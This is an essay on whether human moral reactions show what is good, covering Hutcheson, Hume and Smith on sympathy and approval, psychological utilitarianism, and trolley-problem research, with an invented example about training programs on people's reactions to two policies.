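# Learning moral approval from human reactions, and what utilitarian psychology shows about what is good

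## The question and the terms it needs

People feel pleasure or distress at what happens to them and at what they see happening to others, and they praise and blame. Philosophers have long asked what these reactions have to do with right and wrong. In eighteenth-century Scotland, Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith built theories of morality on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, the first question for such writers was psychological: what in human nature explains why people approve of one thing and blame someone for another?

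Programmers can now train a machine to predict human reactions, or to act so as to produce favourable ones. Such a machine has learned something about people, but it is harder to say whether it has learned anything about what is good. A similar, older difficulty concerns utilitarianism, the ethical theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Even if people with nothing personally at stake do tend to approve of whatever makes everyone happier, it is not at all obvious that this counts in utilitarianism's favour.

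### Two policies and two learners

In an invented case, six people will live under one of two policies. Each person has a number for how well their life goes, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad, and their feelings match their numbers exactly. A hundred spectators, whom neither policy affects, read a description of both and choose one.

| | Five of the six, each | The sixth person | Sum | Spectators who prefer it |
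|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +2 | −6 | 4 | 40 of 100 |
| Policy B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 3 | 60 of 100 |

Suppose we train two programs. The first learns from the feelings of the six affected people, adds up what it predicts for each policy, and ranks A first, by 4 to 3. The second learns from the spectators' choices and ranks B first. Both programs are working properly, since each is accurate about the data its makers chose for it.

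The makers also made choices that the data didn't determine, though. The makers of the first program added six people's feelings, but nothing about those feelings required it. If they had instead ranked the policies by how the worst-off person fares, the same feelings would have put B first, at +0.5 against −6. In the second program, somebody decided that 60 votes should beat 40.

Neither ranking is enough to establish what a government ought to do. That requires a further premise, such as that governments should adopt the policy with the greatest sum, or that the preference of most disinterested people is the right one. No record of people's reactions contains such a premise, which is the problem of getting an "ought" from an "is".

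The numbers are made up, but the spectators' preference is familiar. Caviola and Greene review the psychological research in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* and report that people often prefer to distribute well-being in ways that seem fairer, even when the total is smaller. Some prefer a world where everyone is equally well off to an unequal one with a higher average. In this example, Policy A has the higher average, about 0.67 against 0.5.

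### Descriptive and normative claims

A descriptive claim is about what is the case, including what people approve of. A normative claim is about what is good or right, or what someone ought to do. "Sixty of the hundred spectators prefer B" is descriptive, and "B is the better policy" is normative. A descriptive claim can still contain the word "ought". "Most spectators think that the government ought to adopt B" only describes what spectators think, so someone who favours A can accept it.

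The word "morality" has a normative sense (what actually is good or bad) and a descriptive one (what people judge to be good or bad). The anthropologist Barrett (2026) draws this distinction in *Morality*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, and adds that cognitive science has mostly studied the descriptive sense. So when a newspaper reports that a computer has "learned morality", it could mean that the computer has learned what people judge to be good or bad, or it could be making the much larger claim that the computer has learned what actually is.

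Research on machines needs both kinds of claim, and in *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a way to combine them in one algorithm. Their example is matching donated kidneys to compatible patients. There are never enough kidneys, so one natural aim is to maximise the number of people who receive one. But several matchings may reach that maximum while giving the kidneys to different people. Awad and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could take the aim of maximising recipients from normative utilitarian views, and then break ties using what ordinary people think about features such as a patient's age. This design uses public opinion as data, but the decision to use it only to break ties is normative and does not come from the data.

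They also imagine the algorithm going wrong by giving priority to patients in better general health. Poorer patients would lose out because they tend to have more additional illnesses. A statistician could measure by how much, but calling the result unfair and changing the algorithm for that reason requires a normative claim.

Some people think the two kinds of claim are more closely related. Barrett describes a tradition going back to the sociologist Émile Durkheim on which what is moral is whatever people agree on. If that is right, a good opinion survey also measures the moral facts. Moral realists hold instead that moral facts are independent of what people think, so a whole community can be mistaken. Stating this dispute still requires the distinction, because a survey alone cannot establish that whatever people agree on is right. The view that morality is agreement also gives little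 help when opinion is split 60 to 40.

### Whose reaction it is

The two programs learned from different kinds of reactions. An affected person's reaction is how they feel about what happens to them, and it is evidence about their welfare. A spectator's reaction is how an observer feels about what someone does or what happens to other people, and it is evidence about moral approval.

A person's moral approval of a policy can differ from how they feel living under it. One of the five people at +2 may enjoy life under policy A yet condemn the policy because of what it does to the sixth. The sixth may be miserable but still think A is justified because it does so much for the others. If a questionnaire's only question is "How do you feel about this policy?", the answers will mix the two, and a program that learns from them will learn the mixture.

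Moral approval is a favourable attitude towards an act, a trait of character or an outcome, taken from a standpoint other than one's own interest. The last condition comes from Hume, and *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment* (Sayre-McCord, 2014) explains how it works. If you approve of a man for his good services to you, and your approval depends on concern for yourself, Hume does not count it as moral approval, however warm it is. Hume's own notion is narrower than this definition, since for him only traits of character ultimately earn moral approval. A and B are policies rather than traits, so discussing them requires the wider notion.

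The condition applies to the hundred spectators. If one of them picks B because she suspects she might someday be the sixth person, she is acting out of self-interest, so her vote is poor evidence of moral approval even though it looks the same as the others.

Hume and Smith both use sympathy to explain how a spectator with no stake comes to care. Sympathy is the process by which another person's feeling, or the thought of their situation, produces a feeling in an observer, though Hume and Smith describe the process differently. Sympathy cannot be the only route to a moral judgement. Kauppinen defends a theory in this tradition in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, but still calls it a plain fact that people do not always reach their moral judgements through impartial sympathy.

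Sayre-McCord points out that Hume and Smith both distinguish what happens to win approval from what merits it. Something is approvable if it deserves approval, whether or not anyone approves of it. The hundred spectators' responses show that B has more approval than A, but not that B is more approvable. Hume and Smith did think the two notions were connected, because they held that the approvable is whatever would win approval from the appropriate point of view. But that is a philosophical proposal, and the spectators may not have judged from that point of view.

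### Psychological utilitarianism

Psychological utilitarianism is the descriptive hypothesis that people's moral approval of something follows its expected effect on everyone's happiness. The term is not settled, and other writers may use it differently or not at all.

The strict version of the hypothesis, that approval simply follows total happiness, fails in the invented case because not all hundred spectators preferred A. A looser version holds only that approval tends to rise with total happiness when nothing else interferes. This is much easier to believe, because Caviola and Greene report that people favour worlds with more well-being, all else being equal. Anyone who argues from the hypothesis should say which version they mean.

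The word "expected" also matters, because approval can only respond to what people believe about consequences, and beliefs differ. Sayre-McCord mentions people who do not approve of benevolence because, unlike most people, they think its effects are not beneficial. They are not a counterexample, since their approval still tracks happiness as they (perhaps wrongly) see it. The spectators who chose B might similarly have doubted the description and suspected that a policy that ruins one person in six would soon frighten the other five. To test the hypothesis, a researcher has to find out what people expect as well as what they approve of.

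Even a good match between approval and happiness would not show why spectators approve. The 40 spectators who preferred A may have compared the sums, or they may have chosen the option that is better for more people, since five of the six are better off under A. We can distinguish these explanations by lowering the five gains under A from +2 to +1. A majority still does better under A, but its sum falls to −1, below B's 3. Spectators who go by the majority will still prefer A, while those who go by the sum will switch to B.

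The hypothesis is easy to confuse with three related ideas. One is normative utilitarianism, the ethical theory itself. Either could be true without the other. Caviola and Greene's essay largely catalogues the ways people depart from what utilitarianism prescribes, but they do not treat these departures as a refutation. A theory of what people ought to do can be true even if people don't follow it. Closer conformity would not prove the theory either, since in their view the science of morality cannot show that utilitarianism is correct.

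Psychological hedonism is the descriptive hypothesis that each person ultimately desires only their own pleasure. It differs from psychological utilitarianism, which is about what people approve of and takes everybody into account. *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, a lecture by the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1986), discusses two philosophers whose views illustrate the difference. Hutcheson, as Harman describes him, held that people are innately disposed to like it when others are happy, which is hard to reconcile with hedonism. Hume thought self-interest was a large part of why people tell the truth and keep promises, since nobody wants to do business with a cheat. Yet he made benevolence the only source of an impartial spectator's approval, because such a spectator by definition has nothing to gain or lose. On Hume's account, a merchant can be honest mainly for the sake of future trade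 and still sincerely admire honesty in a stranger, so evidence that people act selfishly does not settle what they approve of.

Finally, experimenters use "utilitarian judgement" to mean approving of the sacrifice of one person to save several in a moral puzzle. In the best-known puzzles, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Barrett uses the phrase this way in reporting that such judgements seem to come from slow, deliberate thought. But we can't infer a participant's motive from this answer. Caviola and Greene report that people with low-anxiety psychopathy give it more often than others do, as do patients with damage to a part of the brain that brings emotion into decisions. Neither group seems likely to be unusually devoted to everyone's happiness.

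### Reading a moral theory as an explanation

Psychological utilitarianism is an ethical theory turned into a psychological one. Harman (1994) describes this move in general terms in *Explaining Value*. He is concerned with values "in the descriptive rather than in the normative sense", and asks why people value what they do and what accounts for their feelings, their motivation to act morally and their opinions about duty, rights and justice. A moral theory such as utilitarianism, social-contract theory or Kantianism is normally meant to give a correct account of what people ought to do, and it may imply that they are badly wrong about it. Harman sets that aim aside and considers the theories only so far as he can reinterpret them as potential explanations of people's actual moral reactions.

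This reinterpretation makes spectators' choices evidence for or against utilitarianism. On the normative reading, utilitarianism recommends A, so a utilitarian can reply that the 60 spectators who chose B were wrong. But as an explanation, the theory predicts that spectators will choose A, so those 60 choices are evidence against it even if they were morally wrong. The reinterpretation also puts utilitarianism in competition with other explanations. A social-contract theory, reinterpreted in the same way, might be that people approve of arrangements everyone concerned could accept. Since the sixth person is unlikely to accept −6, this theory predicts a preference for B, which fits the majority's choice but leaves the other 40 unexplained.

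None of this yet connects why people value something with whether it is valuable. In a note to the essay, Harman lists three possible connections between the two kinds of explanation.

Why something is valuable might help explain why people value it. If severe suffering really is bad, then people who have suffered, or have watched others suffer, are well placed to notice. Some of the support for B could come from spectators who have noticed something true about a life at −6. Most people think of their own moral opinions this way, but the explanation requires that there be facts about value for people to notice.

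The second connection runs the other way, and Harman makes it conditional on an impartial-spectator theory of morality. On such a theory, to explain why people value something may be to explain why it is of value. His earlier lecture compares these theories with a theory of colour. To be red is to look red to normal observers in good light, and to be right is to be favoured by impartial, well-informed spectators, or to be something they would favour. A red object may look orange in yellow light, and a right act may seem hateful to biased or ignorant observers. So the 60 votes for B would count in B's favour only if the voters were impartial and knew the relevant facts, or voted as such people would.

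A spectator theory must also avoid circularity. If an act is right because impartial spectators favour it, they must favour it for some reason other than its being right, or they would be favouring it because they favour it. If that reason is everyone's happiness, the theory becomes a form of utilitarianism, and facts about what moves spectators start to matter for ethics. Harman thinks this happens in Hutcheson and Hume but not in Smith, whose spectators do not simply add up pleasures and pains.

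The third connection is that some explanations of why people value something may undermine the belief that it is valuable. Caviola and Greene report that people favour members of their own group, even when the groups are based on something as arbitrary as a preference for one colour over another. Suppose we learned that the 60 people who chose B all belonged to the sixth person's group and the 40 who chose A did not. Most readers would then stop treating the 60 votes as a sign that B is the better policy. They should not conclude that A is better, since the votes for A would be just as suspect, and B may be the better policy for reasons that none of the voters had in mind. The program that learned from the hundred choices would still rank B first and predict those choices just as well as before.

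## How sympathy turns outcomes into approval in Hutcheson, Hume and Smith

Harman's view that Hutcheson's and Hume's theories lead to utilitarianism, while Smith's does not, depends on what the spectator notices about an act, what she then feels, and how that feeling becomes approval.

Harman also wants each theory to explain why people tend to do what spectators would approve of. This can't be a coincidence, but it is also implausible that decent people act to win approval, because wanting approval is different from wanting to do right.

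### Hutcheson's benevolence

According to Hutcheson, when a spectator learns that an act has made people happier or less happy, her innate benevolence makes her like or dislike the act accordingly. His only explanation for this benevolence is that God gave it to us.

The same benevolence also moves agents. Someone who feeds a hungry neighbour wants the neighbour to eat. Onlookers want that too, so they approve, and the giver doesn't have to seek their approval. Hutcheson wrote in 1726, "that Action is best, which procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". Harman takes this to be classical utilitarianism.

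Hutcheson's starting point isn't enough to get from benevolence to the greatest happiness, though. In the earlier example, Policy A gives five people +2 and a sixth −6, while Policy B gives all six +0.5. Suppose a benevolent spectator feels each unit of misery 1.2 times as strongly as each unit of happiness. Policy A gives her 10 units of pleasure and 7.2 of displeasure, a balance of 2.8, and Policy B gives her 3. She prefers B, although she likes other people's happiness as much as anyone does. To reach utilitarianism, Hutcheson needs the much more specific claim that human benevolence weighs happiness and misery on a single scale and counts everyone equally.

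Harman's own objection is that benevolence is too weak to be the whole of moral motivation. Most people's general benevolence is much weaker than their self-interest, but their aversion to killing, stealing or breaking a promise is often at least as strong as their self-interest. This objection is less serious for Hutcheson's account of spectators. Approving of a stranger's generosity requires no sacrifice, so a weak feeling may be enough.

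### How Hume gets from another person's pleasure to approval

Hume also traces the spectator's approval to benevolence, but he tries to explain where the benevolence comes from. *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), begins from the fact that nobody perceives another person's passion directly. We perceive its effects, such as a tone of voice, or its causes, and infer the passion from them. As an example of causes, Hume says that the sight of surgical instruments laid out and irons heating would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began. The inference gives the observer an idea of what the other person feels, and if the idea is lively enough, it turns into the feeling itself.

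Sayre-McCord explains that Hume thought an idea of pain can turn into pain because an idea differs from the experience it represents only by being fainter. In Hume's account, we are always vividly aware of ourselves. When we see someone as related to us, because they resemble us, are near us or are causally connected to us, some of that vividness passes to our idea of their feeling and strengthens it. Sayre-McCord finds Hume's view of ideas implausible, but he points out that the theory of approval doesn't depend on it. The theory requires only that thoughts of other people's pleasures and pains regularly cause pleasure and pain in us.

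Hume knew that even this doesn't always happen, because we also compare ourselves with others, and comparison works against sympathy. Someone safe on shore may enjoy his safety more when he sees a distant ship in a storm. If the ship comes close enough for him to see the terror on the passengers' faces and hear their cries, compassion takes over. So a spectator's response to someone's misery depends on how vividly she imagines it, not only on whether she knows about it.

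Hume thought of approval as a fainter kind of love, and love needs an object, so a sympathetic pleasure alone is not yet approval. Sayre-McCord gives the example of a man who is proud of his beautiful house. The beauty pleases him, and because the house is his, the pleasure makes him feel good about himself. If the house were another person's, the same pleasure could lead him to love that person. Moral approval resembles this second case, with a character trait in place of the house. When a spectator thinks of a woman's generosity and the people it helps, he shares their pleasure through sympathy, and because the generosity is hers, he approves of her for it. Good weather might make just as many people happy, but he would not feel approval because there would be no person to approve of.

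### Hume's argument from usefulness

Hume thinks sympathy lies behind approval mainly because people praise useful qualities even when somebody else benefits. In *Why Utility pleases*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), he considers the rival view that we praise such qualities because we expect to gain from them. He tests it by looking for cases in which private and public interest differ. We praise noble acts in distant countries and past ages, from which we can gain nothing. We also praise an adversary's brave act even when it harms us.

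One of his examples is about the Athenian orators Aeschines and Demosthenes. One got the other banished, then secretly followed him and offered him money to live on in exile. The banished man lamented leaving a city where even his enemies were so generous. Readers still approve of the gift two thousand years later, though they gain nothing from it. Hume adds that approval is warmer when our own interest agrees with the public's, so self-interest can strengthen approval but isn't necessary for it.

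Hume then argues that a means can please us only if we care about its end. Useful traits please us even when they serve strangers, so the happiness of strangers must matter to us at least a little. A defender of self-interest could reply that we imagine ourselves living in ancient Athens and profiting from the generosity of its citizens. Hume answers that an interest we know to be imaginary can't produce a real feeling, especially while our actual interests are still in view.

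This is a good argument against the view that all approval is selfish, but a weaker one for the view that spectators care only about happiness. Someone who admires the orator's gift might admire his mastery of his own resentment, whatever good the money did. In the *Treatise* Hume defends the wider claim by appeal to simplicity. He thinks a tendency to benefit society is enough by itself to explain why we approve of justice, so we shouldn't look for a further cause when another virtue has the same tendency. But a cause that is sufficient in one case may be only one of several in another. Hume allows that some qualities, such as wit, please people immediately, though he thinks reflection on the tendencies of actions has by far the greatest influence.

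By the time of the second *Enquiry*, Hume had stopped trying to explain fellow-feeling. He writes that we needn't ask why we have it, since everyone can find it in themselves and explanation has to stop somewhere. Millican's chapter on Hume's ethics, *Hume*, takes this to imply that Hume now regarded his earlier explanation as a mistake. If so, the later Hume is closer to Hutcheson than Harman's comparison suggests. Both take concern for others as a given, though Hume doesn't appeal to God.

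### The general point of view

Hume raises a serious objection to his own theory. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our compatriots than with foreigners. If approval came from sympathy, it should also vary with how close people are to us. Yet, he says, we give the same approval to the same qualities in China as in England.

Hume replies that we correct for our position, as we do with sight. An object at twice the distance makes a smaller image on the eye, but we don't conclude that it has shrunk. Similarly, a faithful servant may arouse warmer feelings in us than Marcus Brutus does when we read about him in history. We don't call the servant the better man, because we know that we would admire Brutus more if we were equally close to him. We judge by what we would feel from a position that anyone can take up.

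We do this because each person's position is different and keeps changing. If we each described people only as they affected us at the moment, we would constantly contradict one another and could hardly discuss anyone's character.

A spectator who takes the general point of view sets her own interests aside and considers how a trait affects the person who has it and the people who deal with that person. A trait can please her by being useful or agreeable to its possessor or to others. Hume includes the possessor because we admire qualities such as skill in business even in a stranger who will never do anything for us. He thinks only sympathy could make a stranger's success agreeable to us.

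The spectator also judges a trait by its usual effects. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", Hume writes, and we still admire a good man in a dungeon where he can't help anyone. We imagine the benefits the trait normally brings and ignore the bad luck that prevents them. We can also admire a well-designed house that nobody will ever live in, or call one peach tree better than another even though snails have eaten its fruit. Hume concedes that virtue pleases us more when it does some good, but we don't then call it a greater virtue.

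Hume also concedes that the correction is incomplete. Our passions often don't follow it, and sometimes we correct only our language. Approval also doesn't commit us to doing much. I may dislike a house because it is inconvenient for its owner and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. So Hume can accept that benevolence is a weak motive and still make it the source of approval.

Self-interest is then the main explanation for honest behaviour, as with the merchant who wants future trade. Harman thinks this motive is strong enough to produce honest behaviour, but he agrees with Kant that a shopkeeper who gives children the right change only to protect his business does the right thing without a moral motive.

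### Whether Hume's spectator is a utilitarian

In Harman's utilitarian reading of Hume, the spectator's feelings come from the thought of other people's pleasures and pains, so she favours whatever makes people happier. But when she thinks of an act, she associates it with the typical effects of acts like it. Harman therefore says that, so far as Hume's theory is utilitarian, it tends towards rule utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian, in Harman's rough definition, judges an act by how happy acts of that sort tend to make people, whereas an act utilitarian judges it by how happy that particular act makes them.

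Hume's discussion of justice fits this reading. A court may have to take money from a poor man and give it to a rich man who has the legal right to it, and that single decision may do more harm than good. But Hume thinks the general system of property benefits every individual, and that spectators approve of just decisions because they sympathise with society's interest in the system.

But every act belongs to many sorts. Suppose a doctor lies to a frightened patient to calm him. One spectator thinks of other lies and the harm they usually do, while another thinks of other acts of comfort. On Harman's reading, the relevant sort is whichever one comes to the spectator's mind, so these two could reach opposite verdicts while agreeing about everything that happened. The general point of view was meant to correct for nearness and self-interest, and it isn't clear that it would also correct for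 differences in which sort comes to mind.

A deeper problem for the utilitarian reading is that Hume's spectator need not consider everyone's happiness. Sayre-McCord emphasises that the spectator looks at the "narrow circle" in which a person moves. This circle varies with the trait, so we judge a parent mostly by the effects on the family and a statesman by the effects on many more people. In a note to *Why Utility pleases*, Hume observes that when two countries' interests conflict, we judge a statesman by what he does for his own country and disregard the harm to its rivals. Suppose a statesman's policy brings his own country a gain of 10 and a rival a loss of 15, for a net loss of 5. A spectator who added up everyone's happiness would disapprove, but Hume's spectator may well praise the statesman. For this reason, Sayre-McCord denies that Hume evaluates traits by their contribution to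 overall utility.

Harman's side could find some support in the same note. Hume remarks that mankind does better overall when each person looks after his own community, because a vague concern for the whole species would never lead to useful action. A rule utilitarian might say the same. But Hume adds this to his main explanation, which is that we consider a statesman's fellow citizens first and don't expect him to put foreigners' interests ahead of theirs.

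Sayre-McCord has the stronger argument about what the spectator considers. Total happiness might justify our habit of judging a statesman by how he affects his own country, but a spectator with that habit isn't calculating total happiness. If Hume is right about how people approve, approval depends on the expected happiness of a limited group, so the strict version of psychological utilitarianism is false.

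### Smith and the imagined situation

In Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the spectator attends more to another person's situation than to that person's feelings. This explains why we can feel for people who don't feel anything themselves. We pity a man who has lost his reason and doesn't know how badly off he is, and we even sympathise with the dead.

As Sayre-McCord describes it, the spectator imagines being in the other person's place. Sometimes this includes taking on that person's character, as when we console a father for the death of his only son. The spectator then compares her idea of how she would react there with how the person actually reacts. If the two agree, she notices the agreement with pleasure, and this pleasure is her approval. For instance, a furious man puts us off at first, because we see the danger to the people he is angry with and know nothing about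 what they did. Once we learn what provoked him, we may find that we would be angry too.

Hume objected that sympathy can't always be agreeable, since it must hurt to share someone's grief. Smith answered that sharing the grief is painful but noticing that we share it is pleasant, and that approval consists in this second feeling. He also thought a spectator could approve of an emotion without sharing it at the time. Someone in a grave mood can approve of a joke because he knows he would normally laugh at it.

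So far, the spectator has judged only whether a reaction or motive is proper. She considers outcomes when she judges merit, by imagining being one of the people the act affects and asking whether she would feel grateful or resentful. A good outcome isn't enough for her to approve, because her willingness to share their gratitude depends partly on whether she thinks the agent acted properly.

When Smith's spectator considers Policy A, she can enter into the gratitude of the five people who gain and the resentment of the sixth. The mechanism doesn't require her to subtract one from the other. She may think that anyone in the sixth person's position would rightly resent the policy, and side with him even though the sum favours A, or she may not. The sum alone doesn't determine what she will approve of, which is why Harman says that Smith's theory has no utilitarian implication.

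Harman also finds Smith's account of the agent more convincing. People enjoy sympathy, so they tone down their reactions to a level that others can share. A child learns to do this by imagining how it looks to its parents and other people. Eventually it views its own conduct this way out of habit, and the imagined spectator becomes its conscience. The habit began as a way of getting sympathy, but it has changed what the child wants. An adult brought up like this refrains from cheating because she looks at it from an impartial standpoint and doesn't want to do it, not because she wants to please an imaginary audience.

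Custom therefore directly influences approval. When spectators imagine themselves in someone's place, they imagine behaving in ways that people around them find acceptable. For Hume, conventions matter because they are useful, but Smith's spectators may approve of a conventional reaction simply because they would expect it of themselves.

### The man with the scratched knee

Harman illustrates Smith's criticism of Hume with a man who falls, scratches his knee slightly and is terribly upset.

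Hume's spectator sees the man's tears, forms an idea of his distress and begins to feel distress herself. The livelier the idea, the more she feels, and a loud display makes it livelier. She then considers his character. A man who breaks down over a scratch will often be miserable and tiresome company, so the trait is disagreeable to him and to others. She disapproves of it because she sympathises with everyone it affects, including him.

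Smith's spectator imagines having the same scratch on her own knee and finds that she would wince and carry on walking. She understands how upset the man is but doesn't sympathise, and when she notices the mismatch she disapproves. Harman adds that she finds the man's distress harder to put up with than equal distress with a good cause.

Both spectators disapprove, so we can't tell from their verdicts alone which account is correct. Their verdicts can differ if we add a woman who has broken her wrist and is bearing it calmly, and a passer-by who has time to comfort only her or the man. Suppose that the man really is suffering more, and that comforting him would relieve more suffering than comforting her. A spectator who responds only to the amount of suffering will want the passer-by to go to the man. Smith's spectator imagines having each injury, finds the broken wrist far more troubling,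 and is likely to favour the woman.

Hume could bring his account closer to Smith's. His spectator judges an injury by its usual effects, and broken wrists usually hurt more than scratched knees. She can also react to the causes of a feeling, as Hume did to the surgeon's instruments. But for Hume, both are ways of forming an idea of what someone feels, while Smith's spectator uses her own imagined reaction to measure how much feeling the situation warrants. If everyone knows that the man with the scratched knee is suffering more than the woman with the broken wrist, Hume's spectator has little reason to side with the woman, though her imagination may still follow the general rule that broken wrists hurt more.

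Harman points out that Smith's complaint about the word "sympathy" was merely verbal, since Hume could define it however he liked, but the disagreement that grew out of it is substantial. Sayre-McCord explains that, for Smith, the value of a pleasure depends on whether an impartial spectator would approve of it. Adding up pleasures therefore can't determine what is right, because we first have to decide which pleasures are proper. Smith often defends institutions by their good consequences, but he first uses the spectator's standard to decide which consequences are good.

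### Whether Hume endorses the standard he describes

Hume may be offering only a psychological explanation of why people approve of useful and agreeable traits, or he may also be claiming that these traits really are the virtues. Only the second reading would make him any kind of utilitarian in ethics, and even then the label would be anachronistic, because Jeremy Bentham coined it later.

There is good evidence that Hume meant to explain moral approval. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he proposes to collect the qualities people praise and those they blame, and to find what each group has in common. He calls this "a question of fact, not of abstract science". After praising benevolence warmly, he says that recommending it is not his present business. He also complained that moralists move from "is" to "ought" without explanation.

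A few pages later, he writes that there is no surer way to settle a dispute about duty than to find out what is truly in mankind's interests. In one of his examples, people praise giving money to beggars until they notice that it encourages idleness. In another, the ancients admired the killing of tyrants, but experience showed that it made rulers more suspicious and cruel. Such passages look like endorsements, but they also describe people changing their approval as their beliefs about consequences change, and someone with no moral views could have written most of them.

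Hume's attack on the "monkish virtues" is harder to read as only a description of people's opinions. He claims that celibacy, fasting, self-denial and the like serve no purpose and make people duller and more sour. "We justly, therefore, transfer them to the opposite column", he writes, meaning the list of vices. By writing "justly", he judges the transfer to be right. He also makes a claim about merit itself in *Conclusion*, the last section of the same book, where he writes that personal merit "consists altogether" in qualities useful or agreeable to oneself or others.

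Millican accordingly reads Hume as a "utilitarian virtue ethicist", someone who evaluates traits of character by their usefulness and agreeableness. 

He calls the theory a form of virtue ethics because it applies to characters before actions, and utilitarian because of its standard. On his reading, Hume first discovers from ordinary language that nearly everything we call a virtue is useful or agreeable, then invites readers to revise the few judgements that don't fit. The *Treatise* gives this reading some further support. Hutcheson had thought it as absurd to call our moral sense morally good or bad as to call the power of tasting sweet or bitter. Sayre-McCord notes that Hume, by contrast, ends the *Treatise* by claiming that we must approve of the sense of virtue as well as of virtue itself.

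Other scholars doubt that Hume was entitled to go beyond explanation. Davie (1999), in *Hume on Monkish Virtues*, grants that the attack on the monks fits a particular vision of the desirable life, but questions whether it is fully consistent with Hume's philosophy. Willard, in *Hume's Remarks About "Monkish Virtues"*, rejects a similar charge, which he attributes to Lottenbach, that Hume's theory cannot support the condemnation. He thinks the condemnation needs only Hume's method, in which we learn by experience to recognise the moral sentiment, observe which qualities attract it, and arrive at the formula about useful and agreeable traits.

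The texts support Millican's account of what Hume was doing, since Hume plainly condemns the monks and uses his standard to do it. But Willard's defence leaves a difficulty, because many people have sincerely admired fasting and celibacy, and a survey of what attracts approval would have to include them. Hume excludes them by counting only the judgements of people who use their "natural, unprejudiced reason", free from superstition. He may be right that religion has distorted the admirers' feelings, but to show it he would need a reason to distrust their approval other than that it doesn't fit his formula.

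Millican finds a related weakness in the appeal to ordinary language. Everyone agrees that courage is a virtue and rashness a vice, because the words already imply praise and blame. But people can agree on this without agreeing that usefulness determines where courage ends and rashness begins.

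## How far human approval follows the sum of happiness

Hume called the origin of approval a question of fact, but he took most of his evidence from history, literature and ordinary language. Psychologists have since asked many thousands of people moral questions, which allows a more direct test of psychological utilitarianism.

The strict version of the hypothesis makes four predictions about a spectator with nothing at stake. Her approval of an act should depend only on its expected consequences. She should count everyone's happiness equally, and her approval should grow with the number of people the act helps. If several acts are possible, she should prefer the one that does the most good. These predictions can fail separately. Someone might care only about consequences but give extra weight to her compatriots, or count everyone equally but approve no more of helping a million people than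 of helping a thousand.

The experiments also differ in what they measure. Some measure feelings, such as pleasure or distress at the sight of a child in need, while others ask people to judge what someone should do. In *Modern Moral Psychology*, Malle and Robbins distinguish moral emotions from moral judgements and describe a long dispute about which causes the other. A program that reads faces has evidence only about feelings, so we shouldn't assume it would also detect what people conclude when they think a case through.

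### Trolley problems

Trolley problems are useful for testing the first prediction because they vary how one person dies while keeping the number of deaths the same. For each of three such problems, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 website visitors whether a bystander should kill one person to save five (*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*).

| Case | What the bystander can do | Support (average of countries) |
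|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley onto a side track, where it hits one person | 81% |
| Loop | Divert it onto a track that leads back to the five, where one person's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge, so that their body stops it | 51% |

Support fell by 30 percentage points from the first case to the last, and the cases ranked in the same order in all 42 countries. A spectator who cared only about the number of deaths would have given the same answer all three times. The visitors were not typical of those countries, since about three quarters of the 20,000 or so who described themselves were men, and about three quarters were under 32. But a separate study, which the review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes, also found more support for sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case in all 45 countries it covered.

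The overall level of support varies much more. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* summarises the evidence as showing lower acceptance in Eastern countries than in Western ones. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so the difference isn't simply between modern Western societies and everyone else.

Some of the variation may have little to do with moral approval. Awad and colleagues found more support for sacrifice in countries where people can easily form new relationships (the correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They point to earlier research in which people who endorsed sacrifice seemed less trustworthy to others. People who can't easily replace their friends might therefore be more careful about saying that someone should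 push a stranger off a bridge, and an answer given to protect a reputation is poor evidence of what a person approves of.

A defender of the hypothesis could also say that approval is supposed to follow *expected* consequences, and participants may doubt that a body would stop a trolley. That doubt could explain part of the difference between the switch and the footbridge, but it doesn't explain a comparison that Caviola and Greene report. In one experiment, 31% approved of pushing the man off the bridge, while 59% approved of using a switch to open a trapdoor and drop him onto the track. His body has to stop the trolley in both versions, but the killer pushes him by hand only in the first.

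So the prediction that *only* consequences matter is false. But they still matter a great deal, since four fifths of participants in the switch case would have the bystander kill someone to get a better result.

### The dual-process account

Greene explains these answers with the dual-process theory of moral judgement. On this theory, the thought of pushing someone sets off a quick emotional response against it. A slower process of reasoning compares five deaths with one and favours pushing. The two conflict in the footbridge case, and people's answers depend on which is stronger. Diverting a trolley with a switch causes much less alarm, so people usually follow the reasoning.

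Caviola and Greene connect the two processes to two ways of learning. The emotional response is "model-free": the brain attaches a value directly to a kind of action, based on how such actions turned out in the past. A child who has seen that hitting people leads to tears and punishment comes to feel that hitting is bad, and needn't work out the consequences each time. The slower process is "model-based", meaning that the brain represents the situation, predicts what each option would cause, and compares the results.

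Brain injuries provide some of the strongest evidence for the theory. It predicts that patients whose injuries keep emotion out of their decisions will approve of sacrifice more often, and they do. Patients with damage to the hippocampus or the basolateral amygdala tend to approve of it less often. They have trouble reasoning about what an action will cause, and they describe their decisions as more emotional. Healthy people approve of sacrifice more often when they read the problem in a foreign language, perhaps because the foreign language dampens their emotions.

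Other psychologists are less convinced that emotion has this role in moral judgement generally. Malle and Robbins describe a decade of work that casts doubt on the earlier evidence. Some of it suggests that people may recognise an act as wrong before they feel anything about it. If that's right, a refusal to push the man could also come from reasoning, for example about what the bystander is entitled to do to him.

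### Omissions and accidents

The first prediction also implies that it shouldn't matter whether someone causes a harm or knowingly allows it. Caviola and Greene report an experiment about two tennis players whose opponents are about to eat something poisonous. One player recommends the food, and the other chooses not to stop his opponent from eating it. People say the first player is morally worse, even though both chose the same outcome. Psychologists call this omission bias.

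Omission bias also affects decisions outside the laboratory. Some parents hesitate to vaccinate a child because they expect to feel worse if the vaccine harms the child than if the disease does. That feeling is about their own part in the harm, and it could lead them to choose the greater risk.

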